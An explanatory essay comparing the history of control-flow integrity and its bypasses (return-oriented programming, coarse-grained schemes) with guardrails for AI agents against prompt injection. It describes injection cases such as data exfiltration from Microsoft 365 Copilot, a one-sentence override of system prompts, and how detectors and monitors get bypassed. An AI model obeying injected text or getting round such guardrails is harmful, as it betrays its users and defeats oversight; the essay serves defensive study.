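# What the history of control-flow integrity predicts about guardrails for AI agents

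## Why are agent guardrails compared with control-flow integrity?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) is a defence that confines a running program to a map of permitted steps, drawn up before the program starts. This limits what an attacker who has found a bug can make the program do. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) introduced CFI with guarantees that could be established formally, even against powerful adversaries. Researchers have been attacking and repairing it ever since.

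In the last few years, designers of AI agents have borrowed the idea of control-flow integrity (CFI), and often its name. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as sending email, editing files and browsing the web. Some designs, now called plan-constrained agents, use the user's request alone to determine what the agent may do, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. The assumption behind these designs closely resembles the one behind CFI.

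### Code and data in one memory

A program in memory is a row of numbers. Some are instructions for the processor and others are data, such as a name, a price or the text of a message. Modern computers keep both in the same memory, and a number's value doesn't show which it is. The processor holds the address of the next instruction and runs whatever is stored there.

Some of the data in a program's memory determines which instruction the processor runs next. When one function (a self-contained block of code) calls another, the program stores a return address, which is where the first function resumes after the second finishes. That address is usually on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the functions' variables.

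C and C++ do not check that a write stays inside the memory set aside for it. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for a user name and copies in whatever arrives. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory and may overwrite the return address. This is called a buffer overflow. It is the best-known form of memory corruption, in which an attacker exploits a bug to change values in a program's memory. The first Internet worm exploited a buffer overflow in 1988, according to *On the Effectiveness of Type-based Control Flow Integrity* (2018).

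*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) traces how such a bug becomes a takeover. In the classic case, the attacker sends input that is also valid machine code and corrupts the return address so that it points to that input. When the function returns, the processor runs the attacker's data as code. The standard remedy is a rule, enforced by the processor, that a region of memory may be writable or executable but never both. Attackers responded with code reuse, running pieces of the program's existing code in an order nobody intended. No rule about memory regions can stop this, because the code is legitimate. A defender has to step in earlier, as CFI does, by checking where the program is about to jump.

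Another kind of attack, called a non-control-data attack, leaves every code address unchanged. Szekeres and colleagues give the example of a program that stores a yes-or-no value for whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who flips that value gets the administrator's powers, while the program still runs the check its author wrote.

### Instructions and data in one context

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in ordinary software, called the runtime, and gives it tools, which are functions such as "search the web" or "write this file". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, by which an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and illustrates the loop with a user who asks for next week's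 weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime starts a list of messages with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request, and sends the list to the model. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here the weather service and the user's location. The runtime executes the call, adds the forecast to the list, and sends the whole list back. The model then replies with a call to create the spreadsheet, and the loop continues until the job is done.

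So the forecast ends up in the model's context, the same stretch of text that holds the request it serves. If whoever wrote the forecast has slipped in a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may act on it. Such a sentence is a prompt injection, meaning text from an outsider that a language model treats as if its user had written it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Many authors call prompt injection "indirect" when the text reaches the agent through a web page or document, and "direct" when the text is in the user's own prompt. Plan-constrained agents address the indirect kind.

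Prompt injection has succeeded against commercial products. One attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot began with a message that contained a hidden prompt. When the recipient asked Copilot for something ordinary, such as a summary, it found private data and encoded it in an innocent-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven such cases and likens this one to code injection after a buffer overflow.

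A guardrail is a check that developers put around a model to catch attacks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes input guardrails, which inspect what reaches the model, from output guardrails, which inspect its replies and tool calls before they take effect. A guardrail can be a plain rule, such as a list of permitted web addresses, or another model trained to spot attacks. The paper finds that attackers who adapt to a detector often get past it, and that rules take a lot of human labour and generalise badly. People also use the word for any mechanism that limits which tool calls an agent can make, and the comparison with CFI concerns guardrails in this wider sense.

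### Attacker, defender, violation

| | Program with a memory bug | Agent open to prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The program's input and, through the bug, values in its memory | Web pages, documents, messages or tool results that the agent reads |
| What the defender wants to preserve | The order of execution that the source code defines | The actions that the user's request calls for |
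| What counts as a violation | The program jumps to a place the source code never sends it | The agent carries out an action outside its plan or policy |

The agent column follows two recent threat models, which define what an attacker can and cannot do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) assumes an adversary who influences content that the agent encounters and needs no access to the model's internals. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and assumes a more capable attacker. This attacker can plant advertisements or forum posts on the screen, knows the task and the tools, and can roughly predict the plan, but cannot interfere with the model that writes it.

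With both CFI and agent guardrails, an attacker can gain a foothold without causing a violation. Corrupted memory does not breach CFI until the program tries to follow a corrupted code address. Likewise, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a forbidden action as a violation if the system blocks it before execution, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model.

The comparison is weakest in the middle row. A tool can work out from a program's source code where each jump may lead, but an agent's permissions have to be worked out from a sentence or two of English. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in a code repository, and then to summarise the same issue. The two requests need different permissions, which no developer has written down, and the user may well have left things out. A person or a model therefore has to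 work out the permissions again for every task.

### Preventing corruption or limiting the damage

Szekeres and colleagues sort defences by how early they interrupt an attack. Memory safety acts at the start by preventing writes outside their proper place, so the attacker corrupts nothing. Every other defence, including CFI, allows the corruption and tries to stop the attack in a later phase. With CFI, the attacker may overwrite a function's address, and the program checks the address only just before using it.

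In *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025), Erlingsson, one of the four inventors of CFI, recommends four protections, including CFI, but says of memory safety that they "merely attempt to contain the effects of its absence". Attackers will still find some way to change what the software does, but the protections aim to deny them complete control. He accepts this limit because, by the estimates he cites, rewriting the foundations of today's servers in memory-safe languages would take a decade or more. There is some evidence that the protections help. Since Apple began to deploy them in 2019, attacks that run an outsider's code on its client software have become significantly rarer, and their market price has risen sharply. Apple deployed several protections together, though, so nobody can tell from this result how much CFI alone contributed.

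For agents, prevention would mean a model that never obeys an instruction it finds in data. Developers do train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and the user more than a web page, but Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that such training is enough. The processor's ban on running code from writable memory always holds, whereas training works only with some probability. They ask the reader to imagine a memory defence that relied on a ban that worked only most of the time. If a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can use optimisation software to search for the other 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round defences of this type. This is unproven, but the evidence so far supports it. Researchers spent a decade trying to harden image classifiers against deliberately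 misleading pictures, with little lasting success.

The other approach is to assume that the model will sometimes act for the attacker, and to enforce the rules outside the model. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, much as an operating system treats its users. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call for designs in which untrusted text that an agent has read cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects. In practice this requires a runtime monitor, which is ordinary, trusted code that allows or refuses each tool call.

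CFI became important after programs had gained a dependable barrier between code and data, because code-reuse attacks bypassed that barrier. Agents have no such barrier inside the model. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one context. A plan-constrained agent makes up for the missing barrier by keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan.

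Even a perfect barrier against instructions in a document would not stop the document from influencing the model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that follows none of the instructions must still use the document, or there would be no reason to read it. The model's output, including the arguments of its tool calls, therefore reflects what the document's author chose to write.

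### Who made the comparison, and what they concluded

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, a January 2025 position paper by David Williams-King, Adam Oberman, Linh Le and Yoshua Bengio, makes the fullest early argument for the comparison. It is mainly about fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it draws six parallels with computer security. The first is between prompt injection and memory corruption. A developer's instructions and a user's input reach the model as one string, with no strict boundary between them, so "LLM inputs are also LLM commands". C programs had the same weakness, and decades of patches did not fix it. The paper concludes that defenders cannot win an arms race without a clear line between code and data, and would do better to build an environment in which the race does not arise.

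They support this with history and cases rather than experiments. In their most striking case, a single sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions defeated, by their account, the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They also stress that bloggers can maintain working attacks, while defences take substantial effort and generalise poorly. They therefore predict that attackers will keep winning until more principled defences arrive.

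Most of the examples Williams-King and colleagues give have a user attacking a developer's instructions, whereas an agent's user is usually the victim. The same boundary is missing in both situations, so this barely weakens the argument. Their conclusion from the history of memory corruption is more open to dispute. They write that no effective defence has ever withstood further scrutiny from attackers, and they see long-term solutions only in memory-safe languages and formal verification, which means mathematical proof that the code is correct. Two months later, Erlingsson reviewed much the same history and urged everyone to adopt the partial defences. Attackers do keep finding ways round each mitigation, but complete takeovers have become rarer and more expensive where vendors combine several. Partial defences therefore suit a reader who wants fewer disasters next year, but not one who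 wants a guarantee.

Neither paper proposes CFI for agents, an idea that came from people working on agent design. In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described agents that fix a list of tool calls before reading any outside data. They called this a form of "control flow integrity" protection and credited earlier work. In their example, a user tells an assistant to send the day's schedule to the boss, and the assistant plans to read the calendar and then email a fixed address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

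Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, call the separation of planning from execution a strong form of control-flow integrity, but warn that it does not protect the data passed between steps. Foerster and colleagues give the most exact definition of control-flow integrity, in which the planner fixes which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. Keeping untrusted data from influencing the arguments of those calls, or the values that determine which branch runs, is a separate property that planning first does not provide.

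The borrowing continued in 2026, when *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* cited the original CFI paper directly. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as control-flow hijacking and argues that the well-known attacks on agents need no new theory, only protections that operating systems already have. Christodorescu and colleagues agree that the traditional principles can stop many attacks, but they expect some classes of attack to need new solutions, because a model mixes all its inputs and nobody can yet tell which input shaped which part of the output.

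If *Ring-0 by Default* is right, the protections come with a published record of how they failed. Some CFI policies permitted far too many destinations, some attacks followed only permitted paths, and systems for following untrusted data through a program lost track of it. A shared name is poor evidence that agents will fail in the same ways, because a failure should recur only where its cause does. Which of these failures should we expect again in agents that keep to a plan, and which depended on something specific to machine code?

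## How does control-flow integrity work, and what was it meant to stop?

### From injected code to borrowed code

In *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, Shacham (2007) splits the takeover of a program into two tasks. The attacker must divert the program from its normal course and then make it do what the attacker wants. In the classic buffer overflow, attackers accomplished the second task by supplying their own machine code.

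Non-executable memory, the rule that no region may be both writable and executable, stopped attackers from writing their own code into a program's memory and running it. An early version, by a programmer known as Solar Designer, covered only the stack, but later versions covered all of a program's memory. AMD and Intel added a setting to their processors that made the rule easier to enforce, and Microsoft adopted it in Windows XP Service Pack 2.

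Attackers can get around this rule by reusing code that is already loaded. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, libc, which includes functions that programs use to request operating system services. An attacker who controls the stack can make the program "return" into one of these functions, with arguments the attacker chooses, and then into another. Solar Designer was also the first to suggest this attack, called return-to-libc, in 1997.

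Defenders adopted non-executable memory anyway, because return-to-libc seemed weaker than code injection. According to Shacham, they believed this partly because the attacker could only call one function after another, whereas injected code can also branch. The attacker also depended on the functions in the library, so its maintainers might be able to remove the dangerous ones.

Shacham used a technique he called return-oriented programming (ROP) to show that both reasons were wrong. ROP uses pieces of existing code, which later writers call gadgets, that are only two or three instructions long and end in a return instruction. A return instruction takes an address from the stack and sends the processor there, so an attacker who controls the stack can line up addresses that lead from one gadget to the next. In effect, the stack becomes the program and the gadgets become its instruction set.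 Shacham's search tool found thousands of usable gadgets in one version of libc. A small selection was enough for arithmetic, branches and requests to the operating system, and so for any computation.

Removing functions from the library does not help, because nobody put many of these pieces there on purpose. Instructions on x86 processors, the family used in most PCs, vary in length, and the processor can start reading at any byte. Shacham compares x86 code to English printed without spaces, where a reader who starts at the wrong letter finds "dress" inside "address". The technique does not depend on instructions varying in length. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Return-Oriented Programming*, built the same kind of attack for SPARC processors, whose instructions are all the same length.

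Roemer and colleagues say ROP made little practical difference on most systems, because attackers could already use a few library calls to switch off the memory protection and then run injected code. The ability to perform arbitrary computation with a program's existing code mattered in practice only where the protection could not be switched off, as on the iPhone and one model of voting machine. ROP mattered more widely as an argument that keeping malicious code out of a program does not prevent malicious behaviour.

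CFI is best known today as a defence against ROP, but it predates ROP by two years. Abadi and colleagues published it in 2005, and their paper already includes an attack much like ROP. They wrote exploits for a small function that finds the median of a list, and these worked on Windows XP with non-executable memory turned on. One exploit jumped into the middle of an existing function, then ran other pieces of existing code until the attacker had full control. CFI blocks the first jump. ROP defeated non-executable memory in 2007 and defeated weakened versions of CFI only later, as Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues showed in *Out Of Control* in 2014. Roemer and colleagues themselves recommended CFI as a defence that could provably prevent hijacking.

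### A graph drawn in advance

Abadi and colleagues objected that most defences of their day rested on informal reasoning and hidden assumptions, and that attackers had found a way round every one in use. They wanted a rule simple enough to prove things about and efficient enough to apply to existing software.

CFI uses a map of permitted steps, called the control-flow graph, that shows which instruction may follow which. The graph can come from analysis of the source code or the finished machine code, from recordings of the program running, or from a policy written by hand. Abadi and colleagues analysed finished machine code, using a Microsoft tool called Vulcan. Building the graph and adding the checks took about ten seconds per program, and programs grew by 8% on average.

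Most jumps and calls in a program are direct, meaning the instruction itself contains the destination. A tool can check these against the control-flow graph once, before the program runs. They need no further checks as long as nobody can alter the code.

CFI checks computed transfers, where the program looks up the destination as it runs, because an attacker can corrupt the address it uses. A return is one example, since its destination is on the stack. Another is a call through a function pointer, which is a code address that the program keeps as data. Calls and jumps to a new place are commonly known as forward edges of the control-flow graph, and returns as backward edges (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016, *Control-Flow Integrity: Precision, Security, and Performance*). Some later CFI systems check only forward edges.

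### Labels and checks

The 2005 paper illustrates the checks with a function, `sort`, which puts a list in order. Its caller supplies the address of a comparison function, `lt` ("less than") or `gt` ("greater than"), depending on the order wanted. Because `sort` receives this address as data, its call to the comparison function is a computed transfer.

Before the program runs, a tool rewrites its machine code. It puts the same label, an arbitrary number such as 17, at the start of both `lt` and `gt`. It also inserts a check into `sort`, just before the call:

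1. Load the destination address into a register, a small store inside the processor.
2. Read the label at that address.
3. If the label is 17, make the call.
4. If it is anything else, stop the program.

Returns work the same way. The place where `sort` should resume after a comparison has its own label, 23, and both `lt` and `gt` check for that label before they return.

The program loads the address into a register before checking it, because an attacker could change an address left in memory between the check and the jump. The check also has to happen before the jump. An earlier scheme for catching hardware faults put its checks at the destinations, which is good enough against random errors, but an attacker could jump to a point past the check.

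Rewriting machine code is complicated, and a mistake could leave a gap in the protection. Abadi and colleagues therefore added a separate verification step, which inspects the finished program for the right labels and checks. Anyone relying on the result needs to trust only this simple verifier, not the complicated tools that came before it.

### An attacker who controls all the data

Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who can change anything in the program's data memory at any time. Niu and Tan, in *Modular Control-Flow Integrity*, picture this attacker as a second thread that runs alongside the program and can rewrite its memory between any two instructions. Few real bugs give an attacker so much power, but assuming it means the defender doesn't need to know which bugs the program contains or what each one allows.

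The paper lists three assumptions that CFI depends on. The numbers used as labels must not occur anywhere else in the code. The program must not be able to change its own code while running, since an attacker could then erase the checks. It must also not be able to run data as code, since an attacker could then write new code and give it the right label. Non-executable memory provides this last protection, so CFI builds on that older defence and does not replace it. The checks also need a few registers that the attacker cannot alter directly.

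Abadi and colleagues warn that "assumptions are often vulnerabilities". Their own assumptions cause problems for programs that generate code as they run or load unexpected components. They judged that most software is more static. Even the Apache web server, which is built to be extended, has configuration files that limit which modules it can load. The rule that labels must be unique caused another problem. Checking uniqueness requires inspecting the whole program, so each program needed its own specially prepared copy of every shared library. Niu and Tan name this as an important reason CFI spread slowly.

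### What the proof establishes

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, in *A Theory of Secure Control Flow*, work out the theory behind the checks, on a simplified machine. At any moment the machine's state has four parts: the code memory *Mc*, the data memory *Md*, the registers *R*, and the program counter *pc*, which holds the address of the next instruction. The state can change in two ways. In a normal step, the machine carries out an instruction. In an attack step, the attacker replaces the contents of the data memory with anything at all:

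(*Mc*, *Md*, *R*, *pc*) → (*Mc*, *Md′*, *R*, *pc*)

The full version of the rule also lets the attacker change most registers, except the few that the checks use. It does not let the attacker change the code or the program counter.

Suppose a program has all the required labels and checks, and runs from its first instruction through any series of states *S*₀ → *S*₁ → … → *Sₙ*. The theorem is that every step is either an attack step, which leaves the program counter unchanged, or a step that moves the program counter to a place the graph allows. The proof is a long but conventional induction on the execution steps. The result holds however often the attacker intervenes and whatever the attacker writes. Defences that rely on a secret value, such as a random arrangement of memory, cannot offer this guarantee, because an attacker may guess or learn the secret.

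The proof covers only the simplified machine, which has no threads and cannot load libraries as it runs. Abadi and colleagues did not attempt a proof for real x86 processors, partly because nobody had a complete formal description of one. A more important limit for this history is that the theorem takes the graph as given. If the graph allows a transfer the program never needs, an attacker can use it without contradicting the theorem.

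### How merged labels widen the graph

In practice, graphs do allow such transfers. Burow and colleagues explain that any analysis of a program in advance must include some paths that no legitimate run will take, because it cannot determine exactly which values the program will hold at each point. The 2005 prototype used a coarse graph that let every computed call go to any function whose address the program uses as data.

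Labels can loosen the policy further, even when the graph is exact. Suppose a program has two call sites (places that make a computed call). Site 1 may call function A or B, and site 2 may call B or C. Each site checks for a single label, and each function has a single label. A and B must therefore share a label, and so must B and C, which means all three have the same one. The check then also allows site 1 to call C and site 2 to call A.

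| | The graph allows | The shared label allows |
|---|---|---|
| Call site 1 | A, B | A, B, C |
| Call site 2 | B, C | A, B, C |

An attacker who corrupts the function pointer at site 1 can now send the program to C, which is serious if A and B display a file and C deletes one. Niu and Tan state the general rule that classic CFI merges overlapping sets of destinations into one equivalence class, a group of destinations that the checks treat as interchangeable. Merging can also spread. If a third site may call C or D, D joins the class as well.

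Abadi and colleagues knew about this problem and offered remedies. A tool can make two copies of B, one for each site, so that the sets no longer overlap. They proved that such copying can always remove the problem, though it makes the program larger. Alternatively, a destination can have more than one label.

They also thought that a loose policy would often be enough. They argued that even a single label for the whole program would prevent jumps into the middle of functions, which some exploits need. They were right about their own example, the exploit of the median function. But nobody had yet tested whether a determined attacker could succeed using only the destinations that the policy still allowed.

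### The shadow stack

Labels cannot ensure that a function returns to the call that invoked it. In the sorting example, `sort2` calls `sort` twice, once with `lt` and once with `gt`. The places where `sort2` resumes after each call have the same label, 55, so `sort` may return to either one. An attacker who corrupts the return address during the first call can make the program resume after the second.

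A more exact graph would not help, because both returns are legitimate at different times. Göktaş and colleagues point out that with only a fixed graph, even ideal CFI cannot guarantee that a function returns to the call that started it. The right destination depends on which call came last, which is known only at run time.

Abadi and colleagues therefore added a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses. Whenever one function calls another, the inserted code saves the return address on both stacks. When the called function finishes, the program uses the address from the shadow stack and ignores the ordinary copy. Other designs compare the two and stop the program if they differ.

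The second copy is useful only if an attacker who controls all ordinary data memory cannot reach it. Abadi and colleagues kept the shadow stack in a separate memory segment, a feature of x86 processors, and verified that only the inserted code could use that segment. This protection depends on CFI's labels, because without them an attacker might jump to stray bytes that happen to form an instruction for switching segments. The shadow stack, in turn, checks returns more precisely than the labels can. In *Control-Flow Bending* (2015), Carlini, Barresi and colleagues later judged shadow stacks necessary for security. They found that adding one to CFI took away the attacker's ability to run arbitrary code in three of six cases.

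CFI makes other checks dependable in the same way. A developer might add code that checks a file's name before the program opens it, to keep certain files off limits. CFI prevents an attacker from jumping past this check to the instruction that opens the file.

### What it cost

Abadi and colleagues timed their prototype on a standard set of test programs that keep the processor busy. With CFI, the programs took 16% longer to run on average. Some hardly slowed at all, and the worst case, a chess program, took 45% longer. The researchers expected a smaller effect on servers, which spend much of their time waiting for disks and networks.

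With the shadow stack, the average slowdown was 21%, a large improvement on earlier protected shadow stacks in software. The slowdown fell from a published 729% to 5% for the compression program gzip, and from 1,900% to 11% for the compiler gcc.

Even so, a 16% slowdown was probably too much for most vendors. Burow and colleagues cite a survey which found that defences that slow programs by more than 10% are rarely widely adopted, and that industry would like to stay below 5%. By the time they ran their own tests, a decade of work had cut the average slowdown from CFI built into compilers to a few per cent. But most of the systems they timed did not check returns, so the comparison with 2005 overstates the improvement. Processor makers have since built some of these checks into hardware, which Abadi and colleagues had thought unrealistic in the near future.

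### What it stopped, and what it could not

To find out which attacks CFI would stop, Abadi and colleagues examined several well-known exploits by hand, including those of the Blaster and Slammer worms. One exploit used a flaw in how Windows handled JPEG images to corrupt a pointer to an object, so that the program would jump to the attacker's code when it tried to dispose of that object. A label check at that call would have stopped it. They also ran 18 small test programs, adapted from an earlier study of buffer overflows and extended to cover attacks that reuse existing code. With CFI in place, none of the attacks succeeded.

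These are good results against the attacks of the time, but the people who wrote those exploits had not encountered CFI and had no reason to stay within a program's control-flow graph. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that the benefits of any such defence are hard to measure, because a trivial change to a program can break an existing exploit without making the program safer.

They did find one group of exploits that CFI would have missed. The Nimda worm took advantage of web servers that misread certain addresses. Such an address could make a server launch the Windows command shell, a program that carries out typed commands. The server used its normal code for reading an address and starting a program, and went wrong only in which program it started, so a check on each jump would not have detected the attack.

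Abadi and colleagues wrote in their introduction that CFI "is not a panacea" because it does not prevent exploits that stay within the allowed control-flow graph.

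## Why did coarse-grained policies fail?

An attacker has more ways to stay within a program's control-flow graph when the graph is larger. Much of the work on CFI around 2013 made the graph larger, producing what researchers call coarse-grained policies, which allow many more destinations than the program needs. The designers loosened the rules for practical reasons, and their measurements seemed to show that they had given up very little security.

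### Why designers loosened the rules

One reason was speed. Göktaş and colleagues cite slowdowns as high as 25% for one precise version of CFI and 50% for another. A check takes longer when a transfer has many legitimate destinations with different labels, because the program may have to compare several labels to find a match. If all the destinations share one label, one comparison is enough.

Most commercial software also ships as machine code, without its source code or the debugging information that helps an analysis tool tell code from data. *Stitching the Gadgets* (Davi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2014) points out that the tool behind the 2005 prototype needed this debugging information. A company that wanted to protect a program it had bought could seldom supply it.

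Even with good information, the analysis sometimes leaves out a destination the program needs or allows one it doesn't. Göktaş and colleagues give an example with the sorting function. If the program sometimes passes it a third comparison function and the analysis misses this, the check will shut down the program even though no attack has occurred. An unnecessary destination causes no trouble until somebody attacks. A designer who wants customers to keep the protection switched on will therefore prefer too many destinations to too few.

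### What the looser schemes enforced

The looser schemes relaxed the policy most for returns. Instead of using a shadow stack, they let a function return to any instruction directly after a call, anywhere in the program. Large programs contain hundreds of thousands of such instructions.

Two of the schemes checked every computed transfer. Zhang and Sekar (2013) presented bin-CFI in *Control Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries*. It needs neither source code nor debugging information, and they tested it on more than 300 MB of software. The paper won a best-paper award at USENIX Security, a leading conference. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2013) presented CCFIR in *Practical Control Flow Integrity & Randomization for Binary Executables*. CCFIR puts all the legal destinations in one section of memory, in random order, and confines computed transfers to that section.

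Other schemes checked less often and relied partly on how attackers usually behaved. Intel processors can record the last 16 computed transfers, and kBouncer, a defence for Windows, inspects this record whenever the program calls an important operating-system function. ROP attacks jump from one short gadget to the next, while ordinary programs usually run for longer between computed transfers. kBouncer therefore raises an alarm if the last eight stretches of code were all shorter than 20 instructions. ROPecker, for Linux, also predicts what the program will run next. ROPGuard examines only the return addresses on the stack and keeps no history. Microsoft gave prizes to kBouncer and ROPGuard and built some of their mechanisms into EMET, its security tool for Windows.

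| Scheme | When it checks | Main rule | Reported average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| bin-CFI | At every computed transfer | Returns and jumps go to a place after a call or to certain other code addresses; calls go to any known function | 8.5% |
| CCFIR | At every computed transfer | Returns go to a place after a call; calls and jumps go to any known function not on a list of sensitive ones | 2.1% |
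| kBouncer | At important system functions | Recent returns went to places after calls; no run of eight short stretches | 4.0% |
| ROPecker | At risky system calls, and when the program moves to memory pages it has not used recently | No long run of short stretches, past or predicted | 2.6% |
| ROPGuard | At critical Windows functions | Return addresses on the stack point to places after calls | 0.5% |

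The slowdowns come from a survey by Burow and colleagues. Each scheme's developers used different test programs, so small differences between the slowdowns mean little, but all five are well below the original CFI's 16% average.

### The 2014 bypasses

According to Davi and colleagues, the designers of all these schemes claimed that the relaxed rules were enough to stop ROP because they left so little usable code. The claim was plausible because kBouncer's developers had found that only 6% of gadgets start directly after a call. But nobody had shown that 6% was too few for an attack, and in 2014 three research groups separately showed that it was enough.

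Göktaş and colleagues compared bin-CFI, CCFIR and the loosest form of the original CFI, and attacked CCFIR's rules because they were the strictest. They rebuilt a real Internet Explorer 8 exploit, which had won a hacking contest in 2012, to use only transfers that CCFIR allows. It still ran code of the attacker's choice on Windows 7 with non-executable memory and random memory layout switched on. They modelled CCFIR's rules and did not run CCFIR itself. CCFIR's list of sensitive functions did not stop the attack because it restricts only computed calls, and the browser's own code calls some of those functions directly.

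Göktaş and colleagues then found many similar gadgets in all six popular programs they examined: Internet Explorer 9, Firefox, Adobe Reader, Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Internet Explorer 9 alone had about 296,000 simple gadgets that began after a call, and another 18,000 that began at the start of a function. These counts are weaker evidence than a working exploit, since a gadget may be useless in practice. Gadgets that call a sensitive function were much rarer, and the researchers suggested that a defence might eliminate them altogether.

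Combining several loose schemes still left room for attacks. Davi and colleagues took the strictest version of each rule in kBouncer, ROPecker, ROPGuard, EMET 4.1 and bin-CFI and combined them into one policy. Using only the code in a single 848 KB library that nearly every major Windows program loads, they still found enough permitted gadgets for any computation. They adapted existing exploits for Adobe Reader and the media player MPlayer to get past the checks, and built a third attack, on a sample Linux program, to defeat bin-CFI's rule for calls. The final jump in both Windows exploits might have set off bin-CFI, however, and for that step Davi and colleagues pointed to other techniques, including the one Göktaş and colleagues had used.

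Carlini and Wagner (2014), in *ROP is Still Dangerous*, measured how much work a bypass takes. They modified the four real exploits that kBouncer's developers had used to show that it worked, against MPlayer, Adobe Reader, Adobe Flash and Internet Explorer 8, so that kBouncer no longer detected them. Each took less than half a day once they had the original running. They also modified the only real-world exploit that ROPecker's developers had tested so that ROPecker no longer detected it. Finally, they examined ten ordinary Linux programs of 70 KB or more and found enough code in each for an attack that kBouncer would miss. This showed how little code an attacker needs once a program has an exploitable bug, though they did not claim that these ten had one.

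The two history-based schemes were also weak because they relied on a rule against runs of short gadgets, a pattern attackers had used in earlier exploits but could avoid. Carlini and Wagner broke up these runs with longer stretches of code, and also used harmless transfers to push the evidence out of the processor's 16-entry record. Tightening the thresholds would not have solved the problem, because ordinary programs break the rule too. When Davi and colleagues raised the length that counts as "short" from 20 instructions to 30 or 40, each of three standard test programs produced about 20,000 potential false alarms.

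bin-CFI and CCFIR failed for a more basic reason. Their rules describe what a destination looks like, such as "comes after a call", and not whether this part of the program has any business going there. In a large program, an enormous amount of code fits the description.

### A misleading measurement

The designers had a number that made these policies look very strong. Zhang and Sekar proposed average indirect target reduction (AIR), which measures how much of a program a scheme puts out of reach. Suppose a program has *n* computed transfers. Without protection, each could go to any of *S* places. A CFI scheme restricts transfer *j* to a set of destinations *Tⱼ*, which contains |*Tⱼ*| places. Then

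AIR = (1/*n*) × Σ (1 − |*Tⱼ*| / *S*),

where the sum runs over all *n* transfers. An AIR of 0% means no protection, and a score near 100% means that the average transfer has lost almost all its destinations. Göktaş and colleagues note that CFI blocks more than 98% of possible targets even in its loose form.

In 2015, Carlini and colleagues showed that a program with a high AIR can still leave an attacker enough destinations. In a program with 10 MB of code, *S* is about 10 million because an x86 processor can start reading at any byte. An AIR of 99% therefore leaves about 100,000 destinations, and a ROP attack needs only a handful of gadgets. Even a higher AIR may not help. Burow and colleagues calculate that an AIR of 99.9% on the standard C library for Linux, which has 1.8 MB of code, still leaves 1,841 destinations.

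The scores are high largely because most of those 10 million bytes are in the middle of an instruction or a function, where no legitimate transfer would land. Even a crude rule excludes nearly all of them and so scores in the high nineties. Burow and colleagues found that reported scores for CFI schemes are generally above 99%, which makes AIR useless for choosing between them.

Because AIR is an average, it can also be high when one transfer is only loosely restricted. If the 10 MB program has 100 computed transfers, a scheme could restrict 99 of them to a single destination each but let the last one reach a million. The AIR would be 99.9%, yet an attacker who corrupted that last transfer could send it to any of those million destinations, a tenth of the program. AIR also gives every destination the same weight, whether the code there adds two numbers or launches another program.

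Carlini and colleagues proposed replacing the percentage with an attempted attack, which they called the Basic Exploitation Test. The evaluator writes a very small program that has a realistic bug and uses common libraries, then protects it with the scheme under test. The evaluator then picks an attacker's goal, such as running arbitrary code or reading secret memory, and tries to achieve it. If the attack succeeds, the scheme is insecure, because a larger program would give an attacker more to work with. Passing the test is only a minimum standard.

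They ran the test on a policy somewhat stricter than both bin-CFI and CCFIR, using a program of about 30 lines. The policy cut the possible destinations from 1,850,580 to 19,611, for an AIR of 99.06%, and the number of gadgets from 128,929 to 1,462. Five of those gadgets, all in the standard C library, were enough to achieve every goal on the list, including running arbitrary code.

A drawback of this test is that the result depends on who is attacking. Burow and colleagues regard analysis by human attackers as the ideal way to compare CFI schemes, but they could not see how to do it fairly. Someone would have to decide how many analysts to use, on which programs, and how to combine their results. A percentage such as AIR is much easier to produce, which probably helps explain why researchers kept reporting it.

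### What finer policies added

None of the three groups concluded in 2014 that defenders should abandon CFI. Göktaş and colleagues accepted that even the loose schemes make an attacker's job harder. The half-days that Carlini and Wagner spent on the extra work suggest it was not much harder. Carlini and Wagner did not consider this effort meaningful for a trained developer, because writing an exploit is already long and difficult work. Davi and colleagues also thought the loose schemes too weak to deter skilled attackers, and objected to giving up security for small gains in speed.

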